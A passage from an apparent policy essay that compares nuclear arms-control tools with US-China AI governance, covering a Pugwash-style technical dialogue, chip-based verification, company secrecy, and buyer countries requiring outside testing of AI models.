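| Build on a shared fear | Nuclear war | In part, mainly for accidents |
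| Rely on governments to carry out what they sign | Superpower treaties | In part, because they must first bind their companies |
| Set up a hotline | 1963 | Yes, if an official may answer it |
| Go ahead without the states that have the weapon | Nuclear ban, 2017 | In part, and possibly better than before |

The Pugwash lesson holds because AI raises the same kind of technical question as the black boxes did. Chinese and American engineers could test together whether a device on a chip can tell training from ordinary use, without either government conceding anything first. But company engineers have much of the necessary knowledge that professors lack, and many are under contract not to share it with competitors, let alone a foreign country. The organizers would therefore need permission from employers as well as governments. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security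 interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials also value the official talks for what they reveal about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Because Chinese officials can read this too, they may send people who know less.

The last row is the most surprising. The nuclear ban treaty has had little effect on the countries that stayed out, but AI companies, unlike the makers of nuclear missiles, want customers everywhere. Countries with no frontier laboratory of their own could agree to buy only from developers that accept outside testing, much as the IDAIS scientists suggested in Venice. A company in California or Hangzhou that refused testing would then lose those customers. The method would work only on models that companies want to sell, so it would put no pressure on a laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own research.
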